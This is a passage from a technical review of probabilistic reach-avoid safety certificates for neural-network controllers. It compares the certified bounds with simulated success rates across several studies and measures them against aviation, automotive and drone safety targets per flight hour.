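Wicker and colleagues report much larger gaps. Their task is to steer a point mass, with two position and two velocity variables, past obstacles to a goal within 50 steps. The plant model is a Bayesian neural network with 50 hidden neurons. It is the only network in these results, because the policies in the table are lookup tables.

The paper compares two kinds of policy. The learned policy comes from reinforcement learning, with a reward for approaching the goal and a penalty for approaching obstacles. The synthesised policy is built to be certifiable. In each cell and at each step, the backward recursion tries 100 actions and keeps the one with the highest lower bound. Certifying a policy takes about 6 hours on 90 logical processor cores, and building a certifiable one takes about 8 hours. The last column below is the average bound divided by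 the share of states with a bound above zero.

| Obstacles | Policy | Simulated success | Average bound, all states | States with a bound above zero | Average bound in those states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | learned | 78.9% | 21.2% | 63.9% | 33% |
| Three | learned | 80.5% | 19.2% | 48.4% | 40% |
| Zigzag of five | learned | 81.5% | 18.9% | 19.3% | 98% |
| One | built to be certifiable | 94% | 78.9% | 80.8% | 98% |
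| Three | built to be certifiable | 94% | 59.7% | 62.4% | 96% |
| Zigzag of five | built to be certifiable | 100% | 71.0% | 91.0% | 78% |

Simulated success rates exceed the bounds by 58 to 63 points for the learned policies and by 15 to 34 points for the certifiable ones. Even a perfectly tight bound would leave a gap, because the bound is an average over the whole state space, including states right beside an obstacle and states that a sensible run never visits. The simulated rate comes from 500 runs, presumably from the task's own starting position, as in the plotted runs.

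The average over all states also doesn't show where the proof fails. For the learned policy on the zigzag course, the recursion proves a bound above zero in 19% of the states, and the average bound in those states is about 98%. With one obstacle, it proves a bound above zero in 64% of the states, but their average bound is only 33%. The averages over all states are nearly equal, at 18.9% and 21.2%. Judging a particular task would require the bound at its starting state.

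The bounds are loose partly because the recursion truncates the Gaussian noise. For each state variable, it considers only a range that contains the noise with probability 99%, and it counts everything outside the range as failure. With four variables, this multiplies the bound by at most 0.99^4, or 96.1%, at each step. A state ten steps from the goal therefore has a bound of at most 67%, and a state 50 steps away has a bound of at most 13%.

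This factor is hard to reconcile with the table. For the certifiable policy with one obstacle, the bound averages 97.7% over the states where it is above zero, but the factor caps it at 96.1% everywhere outside the goal. Either at least two fifths of those states lie in the goal, or the published averages leave out the factor.

The method for fitting the plant model also changes the bound. For the results in the table, Wicker and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weights from the distribution that fits the data. They repeated the one-obstacle task with variational inference, which fits a simpler Gaussian distribution and tends to understate uncertainty. The average bound for the learned policy rose from 21.2% to 39.9%, while simulated success rose only from 78.9% to 83.2%. Much of the increase in the bound may come from understated uncertainty, so the higher bound is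 better only if the new plant model is at least as good.

In a separate test, they varied the depth of the plant model's network, keeping 12 neurons per layer and otherwise similar settings. The average bound was 0.811 with one layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Sampling more weights for the three-layer network raised its bound to 0.867 but took 1.5 times the computing time. Many states that previously had no guarantee then had bounds above 0.6. So the drop with depth came mostly from too little sampling, and a deeper network needs more computation for an equally good bound. The test doesn't show how much the same extra sampling would have raised the one-layer bound.

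### Bounds from above as well as below

A proved upper bound on a probability limits how loose the lower bound can be, without any simulation. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves both bounds for four systems with neural controllers: the cartpole, the pendulum and two verification benchmarks called Tora and B1. The task is only to avoid the unsafe set. The randomness comes from the sensors, which add uniform noise of up to r to the controller's observation of each state variable.

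The upper bound uses a function B with values between 0 and 1. Outside the unsafe set, B must be at most γ times its own expected next value, for some γ below 1. Applying this inequality step after step multiplies the contribution of later states by γ each time, so runs that never become unsafe contribute nothing in the limit. Each run that does become unsafe contributes at most 1. B at the starting state is therefore at most the probability of ever becoming unsafe, and the probability of staying safe is at most 1 − B. (The published theorem also asks for B to be lower on the unsafe set than on the initial set. No function can meet that together with the other conditions, and the argument doesn't need it, so it is probably a misprint.)

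On the random walk from the first section, with γ = 0.999, the best such function gives a proven lower bound of 0.821% on the failure probability. The near-optimal RASM there gave a proven upper bound of 0.834%. The true value, 0.826%, lies between these bounds, which were both obtained without simulation.

Zhi and colleagues plot their bounds as curves alongside simulated success rates. They average each bound over 10,000 random starting states and simulate from the same states, so the two are directly comparable. The simulated rates lie between the lower and upper bounds for all four systems, over both unlimited and fixed horizons. Over unlimited time, however, the lower bounds approach zero, so they also compute bounds for fixed horizons.

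Their counts of simulated failures are harder to interpret because the total number of runs is unclear. At the highest noise level in each test, they count 207 failed runs for the cartpole, 720 for the pendulum, 1,113 for Tora and 43 for B1. They describe the simulation as 10,000 runs from each of 10,000 starting states. Read literally, that is 100 million runs, and Tora's simulated probability of safety would be 99.999%. If they ran only one simulation from each starting state, it would be 89%.

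For fixed horizons, they use the linear bound η + βN described earlier and a new exponential bound, which they find tighter over long horizons. As printed, the exponential lower bound is not valid in general. It requires the expected next value of B to be at most B/α + β, for constants α and β. If a system becomes unsafe with probability 10% at every step, and B is 0 while it is safe and 1 once it is unsafe, this condition holds with α = 10 and β = 0.1. The formula then gives a lower bound of 89% on the probability of staying safe for two steps, but the true probability is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

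The formula bounds the chance of being unsafe at the last step, but not always the chance of becoming unsafe along the way. For α above 1, it bounds both if αβ/(α − 1) is at least 1, but then the guarantee falls to zero over a long enough horizon. The plotted exponential curves lie on the correct side of the simulated rates, but that alone doesn't prove that they are bounds.

Zhi and colleagues also tightened the bounds by changing how they search for certificates. The usual training loss only penalises violated conditions, so it does nothing to tighten the bound. They added a term that penalises a bound for falling short of the simulated rate. The simulations guide the search but are not part of the proof, because the verifier still has to check the resulting certificate. On average, the added term improved the lower bounds by 47.5% and the upper bounds by 31.7% for the same systems and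 conditions.

A relaxed certificate can rise slightly in a single step, as long as it doesn't rise over two steps together. Relaxed certificates are easier to find, and training and checking them took about 25% less time on average. But the failure bound becomes 2B(x0) + c, where c is the largest expected rise in one step, so the same function B gives a bound at least twice as large. For the cartpole at r = 0.01 and Tora at r = 0.02, relaxed certificates proved that the system was certain to stay safe, which ordinary certificates had failed to do.

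### One system, several conditions

If two methods certify different controllers, their bounds are hard to compare. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by testing several kinds of certificate on the same systems, none of which has a neural controller. Besides the RASM, they test these conditions:

- The permanent-safety condition is the one from the first section that relies on staying safe forever to prove arrival.
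- The relaxed exact condition is the one from the first section that proves the exact probability on the walk.
- The multiplicative RASM must shrink by a constant factor in expectation at each step, whereas the ordinary RASM must fall by a fixed amount.
- The discounted condition uses a function h that is at least p on the initial set, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 outside the safe set. At every other state, h must be at most λ times its expected next value, for some λ below 1.
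- The two-function condition replaces the discount with a second, bounded function.

In one example, the second state variable drifts towards 2, while the safe set is a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Every run therefore eventually leaves the safe set, but it may pass through the target first. The permanent-safety condition cannot prove anything here, and it failed even when the required probability was 15%. The discounted condition proved a bound of 65% with a polynomial of degree 16.

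Cao and colleagues trained neural certificates with two hidden layers for a small linear system from Žikelić and colleagues. The system has no controller and contracts towards the target by itself. Cao and colleagues allowed ten rounds of training and checking for each attempt.

| Condition | 4 neurons per layer, 60% required | 4 neurons per layer, 80% required | 8 neurons per layer, 80% required |
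|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent safety | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Relaxed exact condition | proved | no proof | proved |
| RASM | proved | no proof | proved |
| Multiplicative RASM | proved | no proof | proved |
| Discounted condition | proved | proved | proved |
| Two-function condition | proved | proved | proved |

The true reach-avoid probability in this example is exactly 1. From any allowed start, the first variable is at most 0.105 in absolute value after one step and 0.077 after two, whatever the noise, and the second variable is even smaller. The target extends to 0.1 in both variables, so every run reaches it within two steps and never comes near the unsafe region. With four neurons per layer, a RASM search that stopped at 60% would have given an upper bound of 40% on the failure probability, which is actually 0.

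The discounted condition has an advantage over the RASM near the edge of the safe region. A RASM must fall by at least ε in expectation at every state up to the level 1/(1 − p), which leaves little room where the certificate is already high. In the discounted condition, the required rise is proportional to h, so it vanishes as h approaches zero. Cao and colleagues prove that setting h = 1 − (1 − p)V converts every RASM into a solution of a slightly relaxed discounted condition. The reverse conversion need not work. For the unrelaxed version, they leave open whether a single function can always cover a whole set of starting states.

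But a less demanding condition does not make the search reliable. In two of the polynomial examples, the neural search found no certificate under any condition, while the polynomial search proved bounds of 65% and 90%. On the linear system in the table, the polynomial search proved a bound of 80% under the permanent-safety condition, where both neural networks had failed. Polynomial certificates did better on all three polynomial systems, but the method does not apply to non-polynomial systems, such as a pendulum, whose equations include a sine term.

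### Where the lost probability goes

The table lists the causes of looseness, each with a comparison from the studies described so far. Within each row, the controller and plant model are the same.

| Cause | What changed | Lower bound before | Lower bound after | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate shape | random walk: straight line replaced by a near-exact curve | 80% | 99.17% | 99.17% |
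| Grid cells | Laurenti and Lahijanian's one-dimensional system: cells five times narrower | 75.1% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Network bounds | Wicker and colleagues' three-layer plant model: more sampled weights | 62.1% | 86.7% | unknown |
| Growth with the horizon | returning walk over 120 steps: growth spread evenly over the states | 0% | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| Worst initial state | Katz and colleagues' aircraft: only level flight at the start | 93.95% | 95.27% | unknown |

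**Certificate shape** limits the bound even if every calculation is exact. A low-degree polynomial or a small network may be unable to stay low over the initial set, fall everywhere in between and still be high enough on the unsafe set. Adding coefficients or neurons helps but makes the certificate harder to check.

A backward recursion over grid cells lowers the certified probability at every step because it uses the worst point in each cell. If this reduces the remaining probability by 1% per step, at most 0.99^50, or about 61%, remains after 50 steps.

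**Network bounds** are loose because the usual methods track a range for each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the neurons separately gives only the range −1 to 1. These errors grow from layer to layer, which fits the weaker bounds for the deeper plant models. Smaller cells reduce these errors too, because they narrow the input ranges.

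**The gap grows with the horizon** when a barrier function can rise by a fixed amount per step, and when a proof discards some of the noise at each step, as in the 96.1% factor above. Discarding noise lowers the bound more when the system has more state variables. Wicker and colleagues report a bound of about 50% for a single step of a system with 48 dimensions. If that test also used a 99% range for each variable, the discarded noise alone limits the bound to 0.99^48, or 62%.

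**The worst initial state** widens the gap even when the proof is tight, because a certificate's bound must hold from every initial state and an average over simulated runs does not. Suppose the random walk can start at 1 or 2. Its true failure probability is 0.83% from state 1 and 3.31% from state 2. A simulation that picks the two starts equally often gives about 2.07%, while a perfect certificate for both states gives a failure bound of 3.31%, which is 1.6 times as high. Reporting the worst simulated state, as the polynomial-controller study does, removes this part of the gap but introduces the sampling bias described above.

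These causes interact. A steeper certificate can give a better bound but needs finer cells, and a more flexible one is often a larger network with looser bounds. Extra computing time removed much of the loss in the grid comparison, which has one state variable, and in the sampling comparison, which has four. The 26-point gap for the unmanned aircraft, which has six state variables, remains even though the method uses no grid or network at the proof stage.

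### Checking a bound of one in a million

Badings and colleagues certify failure bounds as small as one in a million. By the zero-failure rule, supporting the same bound by simulation at 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. The published simulations use far fewer. Wicker and colleagues' 500 runs without a failure on the zigzag course support a bound of 0.6%. The 20,000 runs per starting state in the polynomial-controller study could support a bound no lower than 0.015% for any one state, which is 150 times one in a million.

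Three million runs may not be enough either. If the true failure probability is one in a million, the chance of completing them all without a failure is only 5%. At one in ten million, it is 74%. Measuring a failure rate of one in ten million to within about 10% takes roughly a hundred failures, and therefore about a billion runs. Without such a measurement, nobody can calculate the ratio between the failure bound and the true rate, so a certified bound of one in a million might be nearly exact or a thousand times too high.

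For the small benchmarks, three million runs of 50 steps from one starting state are 150 million steps, which take 15 seconds on a computer that simulates ten million steps per second. Repeating the test from 1,000 starting states would take about four hours and would still leave the states in between untested. A simulator that runs in real time, with 40 seconds per encounter as in the VerticalCAS study, would need 3.8 years for one starting state.

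Simulation is much better at exposing a wrong certificate than at confirming a right one. If the certified failure probability is at most one in a million, 100,000 runs should produce at most 0.1 failures on average. Three or more failures would occur by chance less than once in 6,000 such tests, so they would strongly suggest a mistake in the proof, a bug in the verifier's code or a difference between the simulated system and the one in the proof.

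## How far are these values from aviation and road-vehicle targets?

Badings and colleagues proved the lowest failure bounds for neural controllers on the benchmarks, at one in a million per run. For large aircraft, regulators limit each type of catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. Comparing the bounds with official targets requires converting runs into hours and allowing for differences in what the targets limit, since some limit dangerous conditions and others limit broken parts or deaths.

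### What the official targets count

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives its targets for large aircraft in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one acceptable way to comply with the law. The targets apply to failure conditions, such as a complete loss of pitch control. A failure condition results from one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people in or near it. The FAA calls a condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The target for each catastrophic condition is an average rate on the order of 10^−9 per flight hour or less. The average is the expected number of occurrences over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. Because the target is "on the order of" 10^−9, the FAA may accept a calculated rate of up to 3 × 10^−9.

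Sassofia (2024), a training company, gives the same limit for catastrophic conditions in its summary of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules.

The 10^−9 limit comes from accident statistics. According to Vertical's *understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide in the 1970s, and about a tenth of them involved aircraft systems, or four per ten million hours. The objective for all systems together became less than one per ten million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each one is allowed a hundredth of 10^−7, or 10^−9 per flight hour. The federation adds that EASA plans to apply the same limit to some electric vertical-takeoff aircraft that carry passengers over cities.

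For cars, the international standard ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. At its highest integrity level, the target is fewer than 10^−8 violations of a safety goal per hour from random hardware failures, which are physical faults in parts such as memory chips. An example of a safety goal is "the car must not brake without reason". The target doesn't count cases where a neural network on a healthy chip steers into a wall. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and it sets no general numerical limit.

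The EU regulation on automated driving systems (2022/1426) gives an indicative figure of 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. For drones, European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), whose target is at most one death on the ground per million flight hours.

| Rule | What it counts | Limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
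| FAA and EASA, catastrophic | one failure condition that would kill several people | 10^−9 |
| FAA, hazardous | one failure condition that greatly reduces safety margins, or seriously injures or kills a few people | 10^−7 |
| FAA, major | one failure condition that significantly reduces safety margins | 10^−5 |
| FAA, minor | one failure condition that slightly reduces safety margins | 10^−3 |
| ISO 26262, highest level | random hardware failures that violate a safety goal | 10^−8 |
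| EU automated driving | deaths | 10^−7 (indicative) |
| SORA, drones | deaths of people on the ground | 10^−6 |

### From runs to hours

To compare a certified bound with these limits, suppose that a controller runs back-to-back 10-second episodes, or 360 an hour. Suppose also that every episode starts in the initial set, the plant model is exact, and every failure is catastrophic. A certified bound holds from every state in the initial set, whatever happened in earlier episodes, so the failure bounds add up. A bound of 10^−6 per episode then allows up to 3.6 × 10^−4 failures per hour, which is 360,000 times the limit for catastrophic conditions. The true failure rate could be far lower, but the proof doesn't show that.

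The rate does meet the FAA's limit for minor conditions, such as a slight increase in crew workload, but the FAA doesn't require a calculation for those conditions.

Žikelić and colleagues' 92.1% bound for the pendulum is too weak to give a useful hourly failure rate. It allows failure in up to 7.9% of episodes, or about 28 failures an hour at 360 episodes an hour. The certified probability of an hour without failure is 0.921^360, or about 10^−13.

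These results depend on the assumed length and number of episodes. If each episode lasted 100 seconds with the same failure bound, the hourly rate would be a tenth as high. Under an FAA rule for conditions that can occur only in one phase of flight, such as landing, a manufacturer must divide the probability per flight by one hour, not by the length of the flight. A controller that runs once per flight with a failure bound of 10^−6 would therefore count as 10^−6 per hour, which is 1,000 times the catastrophic limit instead of 360,000 times.

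### Working back to the certificate

Under the same assumptions, a limit of 10^−9 per hour, divided among 360 episodes, allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10^−12 per episode. To prove this, an ordinary RASM would have to rise from at most 1 on the initial set to 3.6 × 10^11 on the unsafe set. A logRASM would have to rise from 0 to ln(3.6 × 10^11), or 26.6, compared with 13.8 for a bound of one in a million. The logRASM would have to reach 24.3 for the ISO 26262 figure and 19.7 for the drone figure, if every controller failure counted against them. For a controller that runs once per flight, it would have to reach 20.7 to meet the catastrophic limit.

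Doubling the height doesn't look like the main difficulty. When Badings and colleagues raised the required probability from 80% to 99.9999%, the required height rose from 1.6 to 13.8, but the average time to find and check a certificate rose only from 77 to 137 seconds on the pendulum. The other two-variable benchmarks took at most about twice as long. The finished certificates take values from about −20 to 75, so networks of this size can represent a range much wider than 26.6. (Values above 13.8 don't strengthen the present proofs, because the verifier checks the expected decrease only below that level.)

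A taller certificate needs finer cells because it is usually steeper. On the pendulum, the bound on the certificate's slope rose from 11 to 120 as the required probability went from 80% to 99.9999%, slightly faster than the height. If the slope grows in proportion to the height as the height rises from 13.8 to 26.6, the cells must be about half as wide. The grid then needs about four times as many cells with two state variables, 14 times as many with four, and 2,600 times as many with twelve. For the small benchmarks, the extra computation is modest.

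A certificate for a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^−12 can exist only if the controller is that safe on the plant model. That is possible on the linear system and the triple integrator, where a good controller always succeeds. For the other benchmarks, the highest achievable reach-avoid probability isn't known.

### The tails of the noise

With a cut-off at six standard deviations, Gaussian noise leaves the modelled range with a probability of 2 × 10^−9 per step, as calculated earlier. An hour has 72,000 steps at the pendulum's time step, so the uncovered probability adds up to 1.4 × 10^−4 per hour. This is 140,000 times the catastrophic limit, even if the certificate proves that the controller never fails within the modelled range.

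Cutting the noise off at eight standard deviations instead reduces the uncovered probability to about 9 × 10^−11 per hour, which would use 9% of the allowance. The modelled range becomes a third wider, so the verifier must divide it into more pieces for the same precision, but this is manageable for one or two noise variables.

Knowing the distribution that far into its tails is harder. Suppose the disturbance is Gaussian, but its standard deviation is three times as large on one step in a million. At 20 steps per second, that happens about once every 14 hours. On such a step, the disturbance exceeds the cut-off at eight ordinary standard deviations with probability 0.8%. The uncovered probability is then 5.5 × 10^−4 per hour, six million times that for a purely Gaussian disturbance. A few hours of recorded wind could easily contain no such step.

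Aircraft designers partly avoid this problem by agreeing on limits in advance. When manufacturers show that equipment works properly, the FAA asks them to consider outside conditions such as turbulence only up to the severity set by certification standards and precedent. A plant model could use the same limit as its cut-off. The certificate would then cover the agreed conditions, and the chance of meeting worse ones would be a separate part of the safety case. Someone would still have to estimate that chance, because the FAA's definition of a failure condition takes bad weather and other external events into account.

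### Errors in the plant model

Badings and colleagues leave the effect of changes in the dynamics for future work, but the slope of a certificate can be used to estimate roughly how much an error in the dynamics could affect its value. If the pendulum's real next state differs from the modelled one by a total of d over both variables, the next value of the logRASM for a 99.9999% reach-avoid probability can be up to 120d higher than assumed in the proof.

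In the pendulum equations, full torque changes the angular velocity by 8 units in one step. If the real motor is 1% stronger than the model and the controller uses a tenth of full torque, the velocity is off by 0.008 and the angle by 0.0004 after one step, so the next value of the certificate could be about 1 higher than expected. If the certificate has no slack in its decrease condition, 14 such steps could use up its whole height of 13.8, leaving no guarantee.

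A stricter check can cover such errors. The verifier would require the logRASM to fall by an extra 120d at each step, with d large enough for every plausible modelling error. This also covers errors that never change, such as a wrong mass or motor constant, because the check would allow for the worst error at every step. It works as long as the controller lowers the certificate's value by more than the error can raise it.

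The assumed limit on the error may also be wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the plant model leaves out something important, in which case the controller would fail once in a thousand hours. The overall failure rate would then be at least 10^−6 per hour, however strong the certificate. To get this part below 10^−9 per hour, the engineers would need to be more than 99.9999% sure of the model. That confidence has to come from flight tests, measurements and experience with similar machines, because a better verifier cannot provide it.

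The FAA treats uncertain inputs in a similar way. It says that an analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions, data and techniques, and asks manufacturers to justify all of them. If a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, it should either build in extra conservatism or show that the conclusion hardly depends on that assumption. The extra decrease adds conservatism that a verifier could check automatically.

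Some plant models also include people, and the FAA currently considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. In the collision-avoidance model that Katz and colleagues used, the pilot accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. A manufacturer could use such a model to compare two designs, but the FAA would have little basis for accepting a failure rate calculated from that 20%.

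### Rounding in the verifier

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, which can make a verifier unsound, meaning that it could accept a false certificate. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. A network with large weights that nearly cancel could produce the same kind of error. Badings and colleagues run their verifier with JAX, a numerical library that uses 32-bit numbers by default. They do not include rounding among the limitations they discuss.

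A 32-bit program cannot store the required success probability when the allowed failure probability is very small. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10^−8, so a success probability of 1 − 2.8 × 10^−12 rounds to exactly 1. The certificate would then have to be infinite on the unsafe set, and no network could pass the test. This error makes the verifier reject good certificates but does not make it accept bad ones. Storing the failure probability instead avoids the error, because 32-bit numbers can represent 2.8 × 10^−12.

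Small rounding errors in the certificate's values have little effect on the failure bound over 200 steps. Suppose that every computed value of a logRASM is wrong by up to 0.0001. The test for expected decrease compares two such values, so it can be wrong by 0.0002. In the worst case, the exponential of the logRASM would grow in expectation by a factor of e^0.0002 per step instead of falling. Over 200 steps, this would raise the failure bound by a factor of 1.04, from 2.8 × 10^−12 to 2.9 × 10^−12. However, the proof that the system eventually reaches the target would fail, because it depends on a strict decrease. The remaining guarantee would cover only avoiding the unsafe set within those 200 steps.

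An ordinary RASM would be much more vulnerable to rounding error. Near the required height of 3.6 × 10^11, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 32,768 apart, so rounding would erase any decrease smaller than about half that. With 64-bit numbers, the spacing is 0.00006.

The verifier's margin probably covers most rounding errors, because the required decrease τK uses a loose upper limit on the certificate's slope. For the pendulum certificates at 99.9999%, LipBaB, a slower program that searches for a tighter limit, lowered the average limit from 120 to 81 within ten minutes, so about a third of the required decrease was unnecessary. If the required decrease in a cell is 0.1, about 0.03 of it is spare, which is 150 times the error of 0.0002 in the example.

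A margin that is probably large enough to cover rounding error is not a proof. A sound verifier would round every lower limit down and every upper limit up at each operation, a standard technique that slows the calculation somewhat. Programming mistakes are a separate danger and can have much larger effects than rounding. The FAA accepts guidelines for airborne software that include tool qualification, which means checking the programs used to produce the evidence. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on a neural certificate would probably have to qualify the verifier or check its results with a second, independently written program.

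### The number of state variables

Adding state variables weakened the results of Badings and colleagues more than raising the required probability did. They certified 99.9999% on all four two-variable benchmarks and on the triple integrator. On the planar robot, the other three-variable benchmark, they certified 99.99% in nine of ten runs but did not certify 99.9999% within the 30-minute time limit. On Drone4D, they certified at most 99.99%, and only in half of the runs.

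With the same 10-second episodes, a bound of 99.99% allows up to 0.036 failures per hour, or one every 28 hours. That is 7.6 orders of magnitude above the limit for catastrophic failures, two orders more than for the pendulum. The full twelve-variable quadrotor model has no certified bound to convert.

Higher state dimension also makes the other problems harder to fix. Covering errors in the plant model requires a larger decrease in the certificate, which makes each check stricter, and a wider range of noise must be split into more pieces, which makes each check slower. These changes matter most where there are already many checks. A tenfold increase in work turns a two-minute proof for a two-variable system into a twenty-minute one, and the 90-minute proof for the four-variable Drone4D into a 15-hour one.

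### Can such a controller be used?

These numbers could be read as ruling out any direct use of a certified neural controller where a failure could kill several people. Even under generous assumptions, the best bounds are 5.6 orders of magnitude above the limit for aircraft, and they were computed for systems much simpler than an aircraft. Test flights cannot make up the difference either, because supporting a failure rate of 10^−9 per hour at 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without a failure.

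The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable, apart from a few narrow exceptions. Failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two copies of the same network therefore offer no protection against the network's own mistakes, because both would choose the same wrong action in the same state. The FAA also says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a condition is extremely improbable. A design that meets the numerical targets provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence". Even a certified bound of 10^−9 per hour would therefore not be enough by itself to approve a neural network as the only control system.

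The other reading is that no single controller has to meet the limit alone. An aircraft can also have a simpler backup controller, a monitor that detects dangerous states, and a pilot who can take over. In an FAA example with two failures, one may go unnoticed for several flights. If that hidden failure is present at most one thousandth of the time, the other component can fail as often as about once per million flight hours, and the combination still meets the limit of 10^−9 per flight hour.

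By the same arithmetic, a neural controller needs a failure bound of 10^−6 per hour if its backup is unavailable at most one time in a thousand and otherwise always succeeds. That is 2.8 × 10^−9 per 10-second episode. The existing bound of 10^−6 per episode is 360 times too high, a gap of 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 5.6 without the backup.

The result depends heavily on the two failures being independent. If 1% of the network's failures have a cause that also makes the backup fail, such as a strong gust or a faulty sensor that both controllers use, the backup fails in about 1.1% of the cases where the aircraft needs it. The combined rate is then 1.1 × 10^−8 per hour, eleven times the limit. Improving the certificate for the network would lower this rate, but a more reliable backup would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining failures would have the shared cause.

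For a system that acts only in emergencies, the FAA asks manufacturers to consider both the system's reliability and the probability of the event it protects against. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues analysed have a failure bound of 6.05% per encounter. If every failure counted as catastrophic, the limit of 10^−9 per flight hour would allow one such encounter in about 60 million flight hours. That requirement is too strict, because most near mid-air collisions are not collisions and the 6.05% applies to the worst starting state. A system of this kind can still be useful with a failure probability of several percent, as long as air traffic control and other safeguards keep encounters rare enough.

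Drones have the easiest target to meet, because it counts deaths on the ground rather than crashes. Under the same assumptions as before, a bound of 10^−6 per episode allows 3.6 × 10^−4 crashes per hour. That meets the SORA target of one death per million hours if at most one crash in 360 kills someone, which may well be true over farmland or open water. The 99.99% bound on Drone4D would meet the target only if at most one crash in 36,000 were fatal, which would be harder to show. Drone4D also models the drone as a point mass, so its bound doesn't apply to an actual drone.

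The FAA distinguishes failures, in which a part no longer works as intended, from errors, which are mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. A neural controller that responds badly to an unusual gust may be working exactly as built, so its behaviour may fit the definition of an error better. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned series of checks that find and correct errors, with more rigorous checks where the consequences are more severe. A reach-avoid certificate could also serve as one of these checks, supporting the claim that the controller meets its requirements on the plant model. Engineers would then not need to convert its failure bound into an hourly rate.
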